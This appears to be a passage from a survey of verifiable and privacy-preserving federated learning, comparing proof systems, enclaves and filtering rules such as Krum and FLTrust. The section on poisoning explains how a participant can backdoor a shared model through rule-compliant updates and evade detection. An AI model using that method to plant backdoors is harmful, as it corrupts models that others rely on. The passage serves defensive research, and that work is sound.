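Google documents a system of this kind, confidential federated analytics, which its phone keyboard, Gboard, uses to find words missing from its dictionaries. Each phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to a program on that list, and it can limit how often anyone may use the same upload. Google publishes the source code and records the policies in a public log, so outsiders can look up what the policies allow.

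This is much more than an operator reveals by only advertising secure aggregation. Phone owners must still trust the processor's manufacturer, the experts who read the code, and Google's own app, which decides what the phone encrypts. The documented use, which is statistical, shows that attested aggregation works for very large numbers of phones, but not that a server training a model this way sends everyone a harmless one.

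### Checks on participants' updates

These checks all concern the server. Participants can cheat too, and a server that receives only masked updates cannot inspect the originals. To address this, each participant can prove something about its update without revealing it.

In ACORN, by Bell and others, a participant sends three proofs with its masked update. The first shows that the participant masked the update correctly and binds the update to a commitment. The second shows that every entry lies within a fixed range, and the third covers any other rule, such as a limit on the update's length as a vector. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, each participant needed about 76 seconds to produce the proofs. The server needed 0.3 seconds to check each participant's proofs, or over two minutes for all 500 participants in the test. ACORN does not prove anything about the sum that the server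 announces.

The limit on length does not work without the limit on entries, because the squared length is computed in modular arithmetic. With the modulus 101, the update (10, 1) has a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101, which is 0 modulo 101. An attacker could therefore pass off a large update as one of length zero.

Two servers can do the checking more efficiently by splitting each update into shares and calculating its length together. ELSA does this, but Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues criticise it in *AlphaFL* for not ensuring that the result is correct. AlphaFL also uses two servers and attaches a tag to every shared value. For example, the tag key might be 7, with one server holding 3 and the other 4. The value 5 then gets the tag 7 × 5 = 35, which the servers also hold in shares. If a server secretly raises the value by 1, it must raise the tag by 7 to pass the final check, but it knows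 only its own share of the key.

AlphaFL's protocol for servers that do not collude with participants takes 25–79% more time than ELSA but sends less data. Each participant computes the tags for its own update and therefore knows the whole key, so a single accomplice could give the key to a server. AlphaFL has a separate protocol that allows for collusion, which an open system needs because a malicious server can easily register devices of its own. Even with that protocol, participants have to rely on one of the two servers to be honest and raise the alarm.

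A scheme with "verifiable" in its title may verify only the participants. *VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) verifies that participants encrypted their updates properly and calculated certain values correctly, but it assumes an honest-but-curious server and would not expose a server that announces a false result.

### Filtering rules

More elaborate rules compare updates with one another. Three are common:

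- Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each entry and averages the rest. If five participants send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 50, the ordinary average is 10.16, but without the extremes it is 0.23.
- Krum measures the distances between updates and keeps the one that lies closest to its neighbours.
- FLTrust needs a small set of clean data, on which the server trains a reference update. It weights each participant's update by how closely its direction matches the reference, and an update that points the opposite way gets weight zero.

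These rules need comparisons, multiplications or sorting, which are slow on encrypted numbers. In Fan, Zhu and colleagues' *ByzSFL* (2025), each participant does this work itself, calculating its own FLTrust weight and proving in zero knowledge that the weight is right, so the server side only has to add encrypted numbers. Fan and colleagues report that this is about 100 times as fast as existing methods. The proof shows that a weight follows from the reference update, but not that the reference is fair. A server that trained the reference on biased data could give its accomplice a high weight, and every proof would still be valid.

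In *PRoVeFL*, the servers filter the updates and can verify that the others did so correctly, as long as one of them is honest. The participants encrypt their updates and multiply them by a shared random number that nobody knows. The servers decrypt and compare only the scaled scores. If three updates have distance scores of 4, 5 and 40 and the random number is 3, the servers see 12, 15 and 120. The order is unchanged, so they can reject the third update without knowing its true score. They do learn that its score is ten times the first, because multiplying all the scores by the same number preserves their ratios. The method works with all three rules above and ran up to 10 times as fast as ELSA.

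### Why a verified sum can still be poisoned

A proof shows that a calculation followed its rule, but a poisoned update can also follow the rule. Suppose ten banks train a loan model together, and each must prove that no entry of its update exceeds 1. One bank wants the model to approve every applicant with a certain unusual job title, so its update adds 0.5 to the weight for that title in each round. The other banks have no such applicants and send 0 for this weight. After averaging, the weight in the shared model rises by 0.05 per round and has risen by 5 after 100 rounds, even though every update was within the limit and every sum was correct.

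Rare inputs are hard to protect because honest participants have no data that would push the weight back. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which backdoors for unusual inputs survived limits on update length for a long time, and attackers avoided detection by occasionally reducing their efforts.

Stricter rules help against cruder attacks. George and colleagues let each participant prove that its new model has a low enough error on data it has committed to. In two rounds of a 100-round simulation, 20% of the 100 participants submitted a model that always predicted the digit 0. The final model's accuracy was 49.4% with the rule and 33.1% without it. The simulation generated no proofs, and the attack was easy to recognise because a model that always predicts 0 has a large error on almost any data.

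A proof that a participant trained exactly as agreed would not stop a bank from training on invented applicants. Rizzini and colleagues point out that a participant can commit to poisoned data and then train on it correctly. The rules could require a bank to register its records with a regulator before training starts, but the regulator would then have to judge whether the records are genuine.

### Proving that somebody added noise

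Noise protects people only if somebody adds it, and random numbers are hard to check because any value could have come up by chance. A party that picks its own noise can choose 0 to improve the model, or a large number to distort it, so the proof has to show how the noise was generated.

One method has the participant commit to a random number before the round. Suppose it commits to 37, and the server then publishes the random number 58. The seed for the noise is their sum, 95. The participant can't steer the seed because it committed first, and the server can't regenerate the noise because it never learns the 37. The participant then has to prove that it derived its noise from this seed and added that noise to the update. According to Rizzini and colleagues, one system puts the entire noise generation into a zero-knowledge circuit, while zkFDL and VerifBFL use verifiable random functions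 to show that the noise was drawn correctly.

Participants who distrust the server need the noise to be hidden from it as well as correctly generated. A server that draws the noise itself can prove that it did so properly, but it still sees the exact sum.

An enclave can solve this problem, because the program inside can add the noise before the sum leaves the protected area. The operator then sees only the noisy result, and participants do not have to add shares of noise and trust each other to do the same. However, an operator could run the program repeatedly on the same updates, with fresh noise each time, and average the results. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the average of 100 runs has a standard deviation of only 1. Google addresses this by limiting how often a program may use an upload. A record in ExclaveFL shows that the program ran at least once with the stated inputs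 and outputs, so it does not rule out other runs.

In ExclaveFL's own test, the participants added the noise. For GPT-2, the noise step took 118 seconds per round with protection and 104 seconds without it, so proving the step added only 14 seconds.

### Coverage and cost

The table compares systems that check the server's work. The claims, as in the earlier section, are that the server admitted the right updates, combined them correctly and showed everyone the same result. Overheads are per round, and those for zkFL, zkFDL, VerifBFL, V-FLEX and Kalapaaking's system come from Rizzini and colleagues.

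| System | Who can check | What the check relies on | Claims about the server | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkFL | Participants or blockchain miners | The proof system and a registry of keys | Combination; same result, through the blockchain | 15 min to prove, 7.5 min to check (ResNet18, 32 participants) |
| zkFDL | Anyone who reads the blockchain | An honest setup | Combination | 1.4–1.8 million gas to check (small network, 10–20 participants) |
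| VerifBFL | Anyone who reads the blockchain | The proof system | Combination | 2.2 s to prove, 0.5 s to check (small network, 5 participants) |
| PoCoFL | Anyone who holds the round's messages | The proof system and honestly generated parameters | Combination, for the recorded set | 121 s to prove, 1.4 s to check (small network, 5 participants) |
| ExclaveFL | An auditor | The processor's manufacturer and a review of the code | All three | 5 s, including the addition (GPT-2, 4 participants) |
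| V-FLEX | Participants | The enclave and the holders of the decryption key | Combination | 0.08 s to produce, 0.01 s to check (small network, 10 participants) |
| Kalapaaking's system | The blockchain's nodes | Intel's enclaves and agreement among the nodes | All three | 2.7 s (VGG16, 40 participants) |

Of the 13 surveyed systems, ten cover the combination claim, three cover the same-result claim, and two cover the admission claim. Those two, ExclaveFL and Kalapaaking's system, are also the only ones that cover all three claims, and both rely on hardware. Three of the 13 check only participants.

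Checks on participants are just as uneven. Six systems check, at least in part, that a participant trained as agreed, and five check that its update stays within limits. Two tie the update to a fixed dataset, and only ExclaveFL addresses the reuse of old evidence.

Difficulty does not explain the gaps. Rizzini and colleagues rated how easy each claim is to implement on a scale of up to 5. Combination got 2, although most systems cover it, while admission got 4.5 and the claim about the same result got 5. The ratings are the survey's own estimates, and its selection of 13 systems excludes schemes based on tags and hashes. Still, the missing checks would often add little work. Checking a model against the hash in a shared log, for instance, takes a phone less time than downloading the model.
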